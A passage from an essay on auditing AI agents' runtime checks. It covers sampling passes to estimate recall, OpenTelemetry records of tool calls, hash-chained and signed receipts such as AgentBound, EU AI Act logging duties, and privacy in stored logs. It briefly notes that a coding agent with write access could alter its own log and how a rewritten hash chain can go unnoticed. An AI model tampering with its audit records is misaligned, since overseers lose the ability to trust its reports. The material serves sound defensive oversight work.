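Staff can also use the estimate of 60 misses to calculate the check's recall. Suppose they examine all 120 alarms and confirm 90. Precision is 90/120, or 75%, and recall is 90/(90 + 60), or 60%. With 12 misses, recall would be 88%, and with 174 it would be 34%. Without the sampled passes, the shop would know the precision but could not estimate the recall.

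The sample has to be random. If staff examine only the refunds that customers complain about, they will find a higher share of failures than the log contains, and they are likely to miss duplicate refunds because few customers complain about being paid twice. The staff also need a different source from the one the check used. If they read the same ledger in the same way, they will repeat the check's mistakes. They also have to be accurate, because failures are rare. If they wrongly marked 0.4% of correct refunds as failures, they would produce about two false findings in a sample of 500, which could account for most of the three failures.

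The other fields help explain a miss. Suppose the record of a missed double payment shows one new ledger entry, read two seconds after the refund, and the statement dates the second payment 40 minutes later. The condition was right, but the harness read the ledger too early, so a second reading the next day would catch such cases. If the ledger had already shown two payments when the harness read it, the fault would be in the code that reads the ledger. A miss can also occur when the recorded values are correct but the condition is too weak, as when the agent refunds the right amount on the wrong order.

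Developers can also test a new version of a condition on the logged values before enforcing it, much as ContrAgent evaluates recorded runs. This works only if the logs contain every value the new version needs. Failures can also serve as training data, as they do for model assertions.

### What OpenTelemetry records about a tool call

Developers rarely build a log from scratch. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, reviewed the public documentation of 12 agent systems and test harnesses. Eleven fully capture tool outputs, and seven keep a structured log, with fixed fields that software can search. The review did not cover records of individual checks.

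OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the data that programs send to monitoring software. It describes each operation as a span with a start and an end time. All the spans of one run share an identifier that links them to the trajectory. As of late 2025, its conventions for generative AI include a span for running a tool. The span can hold the tool's name, type and description, an identifier for the call, and the type of any error. Recording the call's arguments and result is optional because they may contain sensitive data. The conventions also define an event for evaluation results, with a name, a score, a label and an explanation.

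A harness could record a condition's name and verdict in that event. The developer would have to add fields for the condition's version, the values checked, the time each value was read, and the response to the verdict. A blocked call needs its own span because the tool never runs and so doesn't create one. Monitoring systems often save money by keeping only a random share of runs, which would discard most of the rare violations. The harness should keep every false or unknown verdict and a known share of the passes, so that people can still calculate the violation rate.

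### Hash chains and signed receipts

Somebody may have a reason to change a log later. A company might want to hide a failed check from a customer, and a coding agent may simply have write access to the folder where the log is stored. Ng and colleagues propose a hash chain, in which the hash of each event depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the event's content and H is the hash function. If somebody changes the verdict in record 57 from false to true, the hash of that record no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But a person who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every hash from that record onward. Deleting the last ten records also leaves a valid, shorter chain. To detect either change, the company has to keep a recent hash somewhere that this person can't reach.

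*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) also uses signatures. Its system, AgentBound, checks each proposed action against three sets of rules before the action runs: the permissions the owner delegated to the agent, the owner's rules of behavior, and a contract from the site where the action takes place. The result of each check is permit, review or deny, and the strictest result applies. In the paper's example, an advertising agent proposes to launch a campaign. The delegated permissions allow it but the owner's rules require review, so a person has to approve the launch.

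AgentBound then issues a receipt in four steps:

1. The software assembles the action, the identifiers or versions of the rules, the judgments and the decision.
2. The agent signs this content with its private key.
3. The AgentBound service signs the content, the agent's signature and the decision together.
4. The service stores the receipt in a ledger that accepts additions but no changes.

An auditor with the public keys can confirm both signatures. If the owner has kept the old versions of the rules, the auditor can also retrieve the exact versions used, apply them to the recorded action again and compare the result with the recorded decision. The table shows the two tests applied to five hypothetical failures at the shop, where the refund limit is the order's price of 80 dollars.

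| What went wrong | Signatures | Applying the rules again |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody changed 800 to 30 in the stored receipt | **invalid** | not needed |
| The service approved 800 dollars, against its own rules | valid | **different decision** |
| The rules contain no limit on the amount | valid | same decision |
| The database wrongly gave the order's total as 880, and the service approved 800 | valid | same decision |
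| The tool paid an approved refund of 30 twice | valid | same decision |

The signatures show that nobody has altered the record since signing, but not that the check was adequate or the reading was true, so the third and fourth failures pass both tests. The last failure passes because the service issues the receipt before the action runs. To cover it, the harness would need a second signed record with the post-condition's verdict.

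Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on the quality of the rules. They also assume that nobody has stolen the signing keys, that every action passes through the service, and that the ledger is secure. An auditor therefore does not need to trust the agent, but still has to trust the service, which could sign a false reading. Kaul and colleagues have published the design and a plan for testing it, but no experimental results yet.

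Where a recorded result came from matters more than whether the record is signed. Ng and colleagues distinguish hard evidence, which a program can verify without relying on the model, from soft evidence, such as the agent's statement that the tests passed. The log should contain the test program's own output. Ng and colleagues concede that even this output can be wrong, because some tests pass or fail at random.

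### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. These are systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and systems in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. An AI agent that handles a shop's refunds would probably not be high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the main rule. A high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The log must cover events that are relevant for three purposes:

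- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- monitoring by the provider after the system is on the market
- monitoring by the deployer, which is the organization that uses the system.

Article 19 (Council of the European Union, 2024) requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, particularly data protection law, provide otherwise. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers have the same duty. An authority can obtain the provider's logs with a reasoned request. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so they may still have a description of a check long after deleting the records of how it performed.

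None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Omnibus leaves the wording of the three logging articles unchanged, but the Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for AI in regulated products if the law governing the product protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

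The Act doesn't mention individual checks, and Article 12 doesn't require anyone to run pre-condition or post-condition checks, or to record a verdict, a version or passes. If a system does run checks, a failed safety check is presumably an event relevant to identifying a risk, so the system's log should include it. Monitoring arguably requires logging passes too, since the violation rate can't be calculated without them, but the text doesn't settle this. appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*, an engineering guide, proposes logging each use of the model and using the log to find inputs that cause unwanted behavior and to detect gradual changes, neither of which requires logging verdicts.

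Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification. The log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the results. It need not include the input when the search finds no match. From this minimum log, an auditor can estimate how many matches were wrong but not how many people the system failed to recognize. A log that records only violations has the same gap. Here the gap is justified, because storing every face that matched nobody would seriously intrude on privacy.

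### Storage and privacy

If a record takes one kilobyte, the shop's three checks on 10,200 refunds need about 30 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. A company that runs five checks on each of a million tool calls a day would collect 5 gigabytes a day, or about 900 gigabytes in six months. That is still manageable, but records become much larger if the values include whole files or images. In those cases, the harness can store a hash in the record and keep the file elsewhere.

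The company can also keep a full record for a random tenth of the passes and only count the rest. Of 10,000 passes, 1,000 would then have full records, which is enough for a sample of 500. But if a customer disputes one of the other 9,000 refunds, the company can't show what the check read.

A complete log may contain private information, such as a customer's address or a patient's diagnosis. Paduraru and colleagues propose storing only identifiers, hashes and parameters with the sensitive parts removed. A plain hash gives little protection to a value with few possibilities. For example, an order total below 1,000 dollars has only 100,000 possible values in cents, so anyone can hash them all and find the match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this. But an auditor who sees only the hashes of 30 and 80 cannot tell whether 30 ≤ 80, and so cannot repeat a check that compares the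 two values.

A company can store the personal values separately and include only their keyed hashes in the chain of records. When it has to delete a customer's data, it removes the values and the chain remains valid, whereas deleting a whole record would break it. The auditor can still see that the check ran and what the result was, but can't repeat it. The totals for each condition and version contain no customer data, so the company can keep them indefinitely and compare this year's violation rate with last year's.
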